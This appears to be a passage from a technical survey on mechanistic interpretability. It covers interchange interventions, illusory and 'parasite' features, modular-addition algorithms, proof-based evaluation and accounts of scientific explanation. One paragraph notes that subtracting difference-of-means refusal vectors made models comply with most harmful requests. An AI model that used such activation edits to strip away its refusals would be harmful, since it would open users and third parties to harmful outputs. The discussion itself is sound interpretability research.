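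For example, replacing the pair (B₁, B₂) with the pair ("B₁ differs from B₂", B₂) mixes the two blocks. To set B₁ to false, a researcher must then copy the current value of B₂ into the first position, so the intervention no longer sets one block to a fixed value. A rotation that mixes two blocks is unsafe in the same way, although it is linear. However, the theorem assumes that the researcher already knows the right blocks, and finding them is the reason for learning an alignment map. The theorem can be used to show that two representations are equivalent, but not to choose the initial division of a language model's activations.

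Linear maps are therefore a sensible default, mainly because they limit how much of the algorithm the map itself can supply. The case for a match is much stronger if the network solves the task by itself, the same search fails on an untrained copy, and the match holds on new kinds of input. *Parasite Features* (2026) warns that even then, a linear map can imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features.

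## The carried digit in two-digit addition: an intervention that succeeds through the wrong path

A swap can produce exactly the answer that an algorithm predicts by a route the network never normally uses. This can happen even when the swap follows a single fixed direction, so choosing a simple alignment map doesn't prevent it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output:

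hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 2 × second unit + third unit.

The first unit changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. The third therefore seems to carry the signal.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). We patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The dot products of the two activations with v are 1/√2 and 3/√2. Their difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 v = (1, 1, 0) to the base. The base becomes (2, 1, 1), and the output rises from 1 to 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

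The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be 100%, as it would for copying the third unit. But after this patch, the third unit still holds the base's 1. The other 2 comes from the second unit, which no input activates.

Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. Patching either one alone doesn't change the output, and copying both units gives (3, 0, 1), which leaves the output at 1. The patch along v succeeds because v combines the two directions, so a difference in the first unit changes the second.

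### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to name the person who receives something. Other researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the giver was named first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activations have no effect on anything later.

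They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name order in these neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. From the neuron direction, they removed the part that later components can't read, which is the part in the disconnected dimensions. Every direction in the residual stream can be read by some later component, so there they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads don't read.

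The first column of results shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the patch.

| What the patch copies | Fall in preference (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP's neurons | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
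| All the MLP's neurons | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without the part the heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and copying all the neurons made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This result matters most because a random MLP has learned nothing about the order of names.

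The effect may also explain why *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that edits to facts worked at almost every layer. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found single-direction interventions that closely imitated ROME's edits. When they removed the disconnected part, the success score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore make a layer produce a new fact even if that layer never stored the old one.

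### Does a real feature have to avoid the null space?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the third unit, the supposedly real path. The small network's output depends on activations only along (0, 2, 1), so the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part in the null space, (0, −0.4, 0.8), that doesn't. They calculated that patching with the first part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject this path too.

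The 20% depends on using the readable part at its original length of 0.45, as Wu and colleagues did. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line it defines, so they rescale it to length 1, and the third unit then keeps 100% of its effect. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would strengthen their case, but in this network it removes the failure they found.

Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps 100% after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, twice as much as the real path. This output reads only one direction, so the parts of both candidates that it reads lie on the same line. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where later layers read 768 dimensions of the MLP's neurons.

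Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on the 20%. Training doesn't force the directions in which activations vary across inputs to match the directions that affect the next layer. A network can therefore represent something along a direction that lies partly in the null space, so an intervention that uses the null space isn't necessarily unfaithful.

The third unit may not be the only real path in the small network. Makelov and colleagues show that the hidden layer can also be described with three new axes, (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. On these axes, the activation for input x is (x/√2, −3x/√6, 0), and the output is √2 times the first number plus √3 times the third. The first axis, the "illusory" direction, now carries the whole signal. The second is disconnected because it doesn't affect the output, and the third is dormant because its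 value is always zero. The third unit is the only real path only if individual units are the right parts to use, and a purely linear network gives us no reason to prefer them.

For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues have a better reason to call the direction illusory. They accept that the MLP could contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out. But they argue that almost any MLP between two parts that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction, whatever its weights. It would be surprising if all these MLPs took part in the task.

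The two groups also disagreed about how to interpret the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues got nearly the same results, an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They read the 4% as a failure to find anything, since the preference for a name can fall by half without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently moves the preference halfway is important. Their argument is reasonable for judging whether the patch has an effect, but a researcher who required a high IIA would still have rejected the MLP direction.

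Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on facts, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it only had to make the model give the source's answer for that pair and would probably fail on other facts.

Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that a patch can "fabricate" a variable by activating a dormant pathway, and that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

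### Linking two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features*, a 2026 paper by several researchers behind the triviality theorem, describes a broader problem that doesn't depend on the null space. It starts from two kinds of direction. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property. If activations are centred on zero, their dot product with this direction is above some number d for every input with the property and below −d for every input without it. A steering direction controls the output, so the model gives one output when the activations' dot product with this direction is above a threshold t and another when it is below −t.

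An alignment map contains a parasite feature if it uses the discriminative direction to move activations along the steering direction, although the two are "causally independent" in the model. The model may use the discriminative direction for something else, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary text. GPT-2, where the first direction is disconnected and the second is dormant, is therefore a special case.

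The paper proves that invertible linear maps can create such links. When a researcher swaps one number of the re-coded activation, the result always has the form

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes to. The map must satisfy r · w = 1. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, but other linear maps can use two different ones. If the discriminative direction D and the steering direction S are perpendicular, for example, a map can read D and write to D + λS. The number λ sets how far the swap pushes the activation along S.

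Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The second determines the verb, which is "are" above 0.5 and "is" below −0.5. Both "man" and "woman" are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). With λ = 1, the map writes to (1, 1).

| Base | Source | Activation after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (1, 1) | are |
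| woman | man | (−1, −3) | is |
| man | another man | (−1, −1) | is |
| woman | another woman | (1, −1) | is |

Gender now appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it for that purpose. In a real model, activations also vary among subjects of the same gender, and λ magnifies these differences too. For perpendicular directions, the theorem therefore requires

(m + t)/(2d) < λ < g/s.

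Here m is the largest absolute value of any activation along S, g is the smallest distance between an activation and a threshold, and s is the largest difference along D between two inputs of the same gender. The lower limit ensures that a swap between genders changes the verb, and the upper limit ensures that a swap within a gender doesn't. A suitable λ exists if each group is compact enough and the groups are far enough apart.

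The proof also requires a condition that the theorem doesn't list: the network must already give the algorithm's answers without any swap. An algorithm that assigns "are" to feminine subjects predicts "are" in the last row of the table, but the model outputs "is". The map reproduces the changes the algorithm predicts, but not all of its answers. As with the untrained networks, reporting the model's ordinary accuracy would expose this mismatch.

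Restricting the search to rotations makes such links harder to create but doesn't rule them out. With a rotation, we can't choose λ, so the gap between the groups must be larger. If the first number were −4 for men and 4 for women, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 would turn (−4, −1) into (0, 3), and the verb would again be "are". A second theorem in the paper gives the general conditions for rotations.

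### Gender that seems to set the verb

The researchers tried to create this link in Pythia-1B, a model that handles English agreement well. Their made-up algorithm continues "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". They trained alignment maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. Each map rotated the activation at the subject, applied another linear map to two of the resulting numbers, and swapped one of them.

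On the test sentences, these maps strongly affected the verb. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best map raised the odds of the algorithm's verb about 17-fold, while the best rotation raised them about 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, both raised the odds about 12-fold, so a plain rotation may have found a parasite feature there.

The method also linked the topic of a sentence to its sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B. After a swap from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", the model became much more likely to call "The concert was impressive and rewarding" negative. Across such test swaps, the odds of the intended label rose about 37-fold. This effect was less specific to topic, because swaps between two foods or two kinds of entertainment also changed the odds.

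These experiments show that the conditions of the theorem are easy enough to meet in practice. They would mislead few people, because nobody expects a subject's gender to determine whether the verb is plural. A parasite feature is more likely to mislead when the proposed algorithm is plausible.

### An apparent control for the carry

A plausible algorithm for adding two-digit numbers is the usual one, which adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and increases the tens by one if the ones digits sum to more than 9. For 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so there is a carry and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, they sum to 9, so there is no carry. Copying the carry variable from the second problem into the first should therefore change the first answer from 91 to 81.

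Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but earlier researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations. Rotations can miss a variable that a model stores in another form, so trying a slightly more flexible map is reasonable. The researchers trained one on 34,400 pairs of sums. At layer 20, more than 96% of swaps made with this map on new sums changed the answers as the algorithm predicts, which by the usual standard counts as finding the carry.

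They then used the same discriminative signal, whether a sum needs a carry, to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. They trained a new map for each number, and every map reached at least 96.6%. Addition has no carry that changes the answer by 7. This control works like the random tags for probes, and the score for the real task is no better evidence than the scores for the meaningless ones. The control removes the main reason to believe in the map for 10, though it doesn't prove that the map is parasitic.

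For a more direct test, the researchers deleted both dimensions of the map for 10 and let the model finish its computation. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12 ± 0.13% over ten trials in which they deleted two random dimensions instead. If all combinations of ones digits are equally common, 45% of sums need a carry, so a model that never carried would get only about 55% right.

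The result is strong evidence that the model doesn't need these two dimensions from layer 20 onwards, but it doesn't show that the model makes no use of them. Accuracy is 0.32 points lower than the average after deleting random dimensions, a gap about two and a half times the reported spread. If the test used the same 1,000 sums as the swaps, the drop from normal accuracy amounts to three extra mistakes. Random dimensions are also a weak control, because activations probably vary less along them than along a direction that separates the sums so well. Deleting two other dimensions along which activations vary about as much would show whether the small drop is specific to these two.

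Other components may also have compensated for the deletion, as the paper acknowledges. The model could keep a copy of the carry elsewhere, like the small networks that still solved their tasks after Jiang deleted one direction. It could also have used the carry before layer 20. Deleting a feature that the model does use in the same way would show how much damage to expect, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

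### Looking at the two dimensions

The researchers also mapped how the output changes across the plane formed by the two dimensions. For each point, they moved a random test prompt's activation to that point, kept everything else the same, and recorded the change.

In the carry plot, sums with and without a carry form two separate groups along one diagonal. Both groups lie in a region where moving a prompt leaves the answer unchanged. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie along the other diagonal. The plot for gender and verb number has the same pattern.

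For comparison, the researchers made a plot for ordinary number agreement, in which "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". Prompts with singular subjects lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lie in the region that produces plural verbs. A single direction can both separate the prompts and change the verb, so the method can also find a feature that behaves as it should.

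The positions of the prompts are better evidence than the right angle between the diagonals. The map's linear part can stretch the plane, so directions that are perpendicular in the plot may not be perpendicular in the original activations, but stretching can't move a prompt from one output region to another.

The plots also suggest a simple check: copy both numbers instead of one. In the gender example, this changes the activation for "man" from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), and the verb stays "is". For the carry, copying both numbers should put the activation among those of ordinary sums and leave the answer unchanged. For number agreement, it should still change the verb. The MLP direction in GPT-2 fails a similar check, since copying all the neurons didn't switch the model's output to the other name.

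### How strong is the case against the carry feature?

The argument depends on the two directions being causally independent, a term the paper defines only informally. It gives two conditions and describes either one as generally sufficient. One is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that they don't interact inside the model, so that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output.

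Gender and verb number meet the first condition. The carry doesn't, because whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 should affect the tens digit. So the case against the carry feature has to rely on the second condition, and the evidence for that is the plot and the deletion.

The maps for 1 to 9 and the effect of larger pushes make a parasite feature the best explanation for why moving prompts from one group to the other has no effect. A second copy of the carry could also explain this, but if the plane held one of two equivalent copies, we would expect a larger push in the same direction to change the answer eventually. The answer changes along the other diagonal instead. Llama may still represent the carry somewhere else or in a non-linear form.

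### When an unnatural activation matters

An intervention can also mislead by producing activations that the network never produces by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such activations with three common methods: patching with a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of distributed alignment search.

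Activations outside the usual range are hard to avoid when an intervention combines parts of different activations. Suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues call an intervention's departure from natural activations harmless if it has no effect on the computation in question, for example because it lies in the next layer's null space. They call it harmful if it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. They built a small network with two kinds of input in class A and two in class B, then added the difference between the class averages to the B inputs. Both kinds switched to class A, so the outputs alone would not reveal that one switched through a unit that natural A inputs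 also use, and the other only through a unit that no natural input activates.

The harm can also appear only when the context changes. An extended version of the network assigns the second of these patched inputs to class A when a separate context number is below 0.75, and to a third class, C, when it is above 0.75. Without the patch, the context number would have to exceed 1 to produce C. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would conclude that the patch was safe.

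Whether an unnatural activation is harmful depends on the claim. In the three-unit network, the patch produces (2, 1, 1). If the claim is only about controlling the output, neither the 2 in the first unit nor the 1 in the second is a problem. But the 1 activates a hidden pathway, which undermines the claim that x normally reaches the output along this direction.

Checking for unnatural activations would miss some parasite features. In the gender example, swapping "woman" into "man" gives (1, 1), the activation the model would naturally produce for "women". It is normal for the model but wrong for a singular subject. *Parasite Features* makes the same point about steering directions that are active on other inputs.

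A correct swap can also produce an unnatural activation. Removing the carry from 27 + 64 leaves ones digits that sum to 11 with no carry, which cannot happen in a real sum. If the network still stores the 11 at that point, even a perfect intervention must create an unnatural combination. If it has kept only the final digit, 1, the combination is natural, because 20 + 61 also gives a ones digit of 1 with no carry.

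Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to distributed alignment search that keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without lowering IIA. On artificial data, a version of the penalty also helped alignment maps work on classes left out of training. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when the deviations are smaller.

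How much the penalty helps against parasite features would depend on which natural activations it uses as targets. In the gender example, targets from sentences with singular feminine subjects would pull the patched activation from (1, 1) back towards (1, −1), which breaks the false link. For the carry, sums such as 20 + 61 could provide targets for 27 + 64 with its carry removed, but only if the network no longer distinguishes a ones-digit sum of 1 from a sum of 11.

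## Modular addition: a small network whose algorithm was worked out

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) started from a network's weights and found a method that few people would have guessed, whereas the search for a carried digit in Llama-3.1-8B began with the method people learn at school. Their network adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 makes 7. It is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

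A clock face does addition modulo 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network works in a similar way, by turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 is at A = 300° and 3 is at B = 90°. The embedding represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. The attention heads and the MLP then combine these values using two identities from trigonometry:

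cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1. The network then scores each possible answer by cos(A + B − C), where C is the answer's angle. The score is highest when C equals A + B.

One circle is imprecise because answers close to the right one also score highly, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. In the example, the answers 0 and 2 each score 0.87, while the right answer scores 1. A second circle with steps of 150° gives 0 and 2 a score of −0.87 each, so their totals fall to 0 while the right answer's rises to 2. The best wrong answers are now 3 and 11, each with a total of 1. With 113 numbers and a single circle, the best wrong answer would score 99.8%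 as high as the right one. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five circles, each with its own step size, or frequency.

### Which claims the evidence supports

| Evidence | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the MLP's activations along ten directions | The cosine or sine of A + B explains 93% to 98% of the variance in each | Decodable |
| Fitting formulas to single neurons | For 433 of 512 neurons, a formula with one frequency explains over 85% of the variance | Accurately labelled |
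| Removing frequencies from the output | Removing any of the five does serious damage, while removing everything else lowers the loss by 70% | Used by the model |
| Analysing the output weights | Ten waves, a cosine and a sine per frequency, reproduce them with an error below 0.55% | Part of a known computation |
| Following the network through training | The five frequencies become useful before accuracy on new pairs rises | Used by the model, and part of a known computation |

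The labels here are unusually easy to refute because a label like "cosine of A + B" specifies a value for each of the 12,769 input pairs, while one like "coffee" only suggests when a feature should be active. The formula for the output is just as specific, and with one adjustable weight per frequency it explained 95% of the variance in 1.4 million output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the formula omits seems to be mostly noise.

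The ablations are also much more convincing than those for the carry, where deleting the supposed feature barely affected Llama's accuracy. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss. Deleting only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).

None of these tests steers the network towards a chosen answer, so they give little direct evidence that the circles can be used to control its output. But if the account is right, turning each circle forward by one of its steps should raise every answer by one, which can be tested exactly.

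The training results are valuable because the researchers had not used the training process to work out the algorithm. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training pairs, and keeping only the five frequencies gave poor results. This serves as a control because the network had not yet learned to add. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the loss with only those frequencies fell, although performance on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on new pairs then jumped as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. The algorithm was already in place before this jump, which had looked like a sudden discovery. However, the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

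### The clock and the pizza

The middle step was the weakest part of the account. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons but did not show how neurons that only add up inputs and set negative values to zero could multiply cosines and sines.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add without this multiplication. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and called the algorithm with the two identities the "clock". In one network, they fixed the attention so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight. The attention layer could then only average the two points on the circle. For 10 and 3 on the 12-number clock, the average is (0.25, 0.07), inside the circle at 15°. That is half of the 30° needed, so the MLP has to double the angle. They named this algorithm the "pizza" because the averages for each answer fall in a pair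 of opposite slices.

The pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The averages for 10 and 4 and for 11 and 5 are both exactly at the centre, although the answers are 2 and 4. The score for each answer is therefore

|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C),

where the first factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite positions. Zhong and colleagues used this and other differences to tell the algorithms apart.

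| Test | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| How similarly the output responds to changes in the two embeddings (1 = identically) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

How well a formula fits the output is a less reliable test. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each algorithm and found that the other algorithm's formula explained 81% of the variance. In a trained network with fixed attention, the clock formula explained more of the output's variance than the pizza formula (98% against 86%). Nanda and colleagues' 95% fit therefore doesn't by itself rule out the pizza algorithm.

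The task alone doesn't determine the algorithm either. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, with wider networks switching closer to ordinary attention. Only 34% of their one-layer networks met a strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these algorithms unexplained.

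Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the MLP doubles the angle in pizza networks. Each neuron has a preferred angle ψ and pushes the output towards 2ψ. Its activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s − ψ)), where s is the angle of the average of the two points, so it is most active when s equals ψ. Adding up the pushes from eight neurons, with preferred angles 45° apart, turns 15° into about 27°. With 16 neurons, 22.5° apart, the result is 30.3°. The sum approximates an integral, just as narrow rectangles approximate the area under a curve.

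In Yip and colleagues' main network, the output angle was almost exactly twice the input angle (R² above 0.99). They explained why the network's output resembled the clock algorithm's. Most neurons have a weaker second wave at twice the main frequency, which raises the right answer's score for nearly opposite numbers, where the pizza algorithm is weak. The explanation doesn't cover every network. Of the 151 networks they trained, their further tests used only the 100 in which each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency.

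The clock may be rarer than it first seemed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Zhong and colleagues' trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. For the frequencies they examined, the inputs to the MLP formed the same flat disc in both networks, as if both had simply added the two points. They found similar results in hundreds of other networks and concluded that the pure clock does not occur in practice.

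*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an algorithm that both kinds of network could share. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth number, and combining several frequencies leaves only one number. Networks that share this algorithm can still differ in finer detail, and Zhong and colleagues' tests clearly found such differences. If the reanalysis also applies to Nanda and colleagues' network, their account of the circles at the start and the sum of cosines at the end would still hold, but their account of the multiplication would need revising.

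### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a way to measure how much an explanation accounts for. They use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, then score the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the bound is to the true accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but that proof is extremely long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the closeness of the bound as a measure of the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof as a measure of its simplicity.

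The idea was tested on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to.

| Proof | Calculations | Proven accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 |
| Split the network into its three paths and check each | 2²⁵ | 95.3 |
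| Also use the rest of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2 |
| The same, without using which parts hardly vary | 2²¹ | 34.9 |

Splitting the network into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter, because it's then enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. To shorten the proof further, the researchers replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations and assumed that whatever an approximation left out did as much harm as possible. A false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. This is an important advantage over tests that use a flexible alignment map, because the map itself can supply the right answers.

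However, a weak guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. Gross and colleagues found that a bound could become useless if the proof assumed that small errors in several parts combined in the worst way, although in the real network these errors mostly cancelled. Yip and colleagues had a similar problem with their account of the pizza algorithm. Without checking every input, they could prove only that the MLP's sum differed from the integral by at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual difference was 3% to 5%.

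Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared two explanations of networks trained on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. One explanation gave meaningful bounds for most of the networks, but the other had gaps that made it hard to turn into a short proof.

Extending such proofs to large models is difficult because people have so far written them by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main bottleneck. It suggests that crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but share features across layers, would make short proofs easier, but leaves the proof itself to future work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead automates the search for circuits with provable guarantees.

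### Do rival explanations defeat the account?

In the XOR network from the first section, Méloux and colleagues found dozens of working circuits, each of which could be read as logic gates in hundreds of ways. When they repeated the search with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of readings rose with layer size from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match an algorithm to the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one reading, and fewer than 2% had only one match.

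The problem also occurred in a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, so Méloux and colleagues suggest testing explanations against several criteria instead.

These results don't refute the account of modular addition, because the rival interpretations passed much easier tests. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, and an interpretation only has to sort a neuron's activations into zeros and ones. A rival account of modular addition would have to predict the neurons' values on thousands of input pairs, agree with the weights, and explain why deleting ten directions ruins the network's performance while deleting the rest improves it. The pizza algorithm is a serious rival to the clock algorithm because it predicts similar outputs, but other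 kinds of tests could distinguish the two.

The results, like the triviality theorem, weaken an account much more when its only evidence is a circuit that works by itself or a high interchange intervention accuracy. But Méloux and colleagues did not count the rival explanations for modular addition, and researchers dispute the algorithm's middle step, so even this account is not fully settled.

Adding the right test can sometimes remove the ambiguity. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways, and either one alone reproduces the network's answers. An explanation that includes only one pathway wrongly implies that the full network would fail if that pathway were removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that requiring an explanation to give the correct effect of removing any single component leaves only one explanation in this case.

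### Tests on larger models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a large language model, but they can check all the alternatives within a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) did this for language models from three families, testing every subset of the neurons that an explanation would normally report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Ablating the neurons by setting them to zero also led to completely different conclusions than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

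Having several circuits is less of a problem if they all do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found this in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where different inputs for the same task produced different but interchangeable circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied the analysis in ways a careful researcher could defend, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. So it isn't safe to assume that different circuits for one behaviour are versions of the same mechanism.

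In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then compare the variants' activations. To check the method, they use six known algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. The similarity score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task of naming who receives something, GPT-2 and Pythia models resembled models in their own family much more than models in the other family, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits.

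Llama-3.1-8B also does a kind of modular addition when it works out which month comes six months after August. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that it uses waves like those in the small networks, but in a different algorithm. The model first adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It uses the same base-10 mechanism to add hours, days and months. The researchers traced part of this computation to 28 neurons that write to waves of particular periods. Someone who assumed that Llama used the small network's algorithm would have recognised the waves but missed the intermediate 14.

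## What an explanation has to provide: accounts from philosophy and from the field

Few researchers would deny that the account of modular addition explains something, even though they dispute its middle step. A labeled steering vector is a harder case. Cheng and colleagues' difference-of-means vectors for refusal are among the best examples, because subtracting them made models comply with most harmful requests and adding them made the models refuse harmless ones. If one of these models refuses to say how to pick a lock, does attributing the refusal to the refusal vector explain it?

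Calling a method interpretable doesn't explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which can describe a species accurately without explaining its development or behaviour. Philosophers disagree about what must be added to a description to make it an explanation.

### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's answer is that an explanation must show how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different. Woodward (1997) calls these "what if things had been different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of the electric field around a long, straight wire, which has the strength

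E = λ/(2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. Painting the wire changes nothing, so its colour has no place in the explanation.

This requirement rules out some claims that sound like explanations. A man who takes birth control pills doesn't get pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either. For the same reason, citing the idle first number in the toy network from the first section doesn't explain what the network does.

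The refusal vector v passes, since changing how much of it is in the activation h changes whether the model refuses. Steering changes h to h + αv, so the experiments show how refusal depends on α. But without steering, α is 0 for every prompt, so α can't explain why the model refused the question about locks and answered one about doors. To explain that, the researcher needs the amount of v that the prompt itself produces, which is s = v · h when v has length 1. The researcher must then show that the model would have answered the question about locks if s had been the same as for the question about doors.

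Woodward also requires the change to affect the outcome only through the variable in question. The misleading patch in the three-unit network breaks this rule if a researcher describes it as a change to the first unit, because it affects the output through the second unit.

An explanation can meet these conditions and still be shallow. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force a spring exerts, but it fails when the spring stretches too far. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground, but Newton's explains more because it also shows how that speed would change on a heavier planet. Finding out which earlier parts of the model set s would deepen the explanation of refusal in the same way. On Woodward's view, finding refusal vectors in a hundred other models would not deepen it, because that would reveal nothing more about what refusal depends on in this model.

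### Parts, activities and organisation

Other philosophers, known as the new mechanists, expect an explanation to show how a cause produces its effect by identifying the parts of the system, what each part does, and how the parts are organised. A randomised trial can show that a drug cures patients without showing how, and a steering experiment can similarly show that an intervention changes a model's behaviour without showing how.

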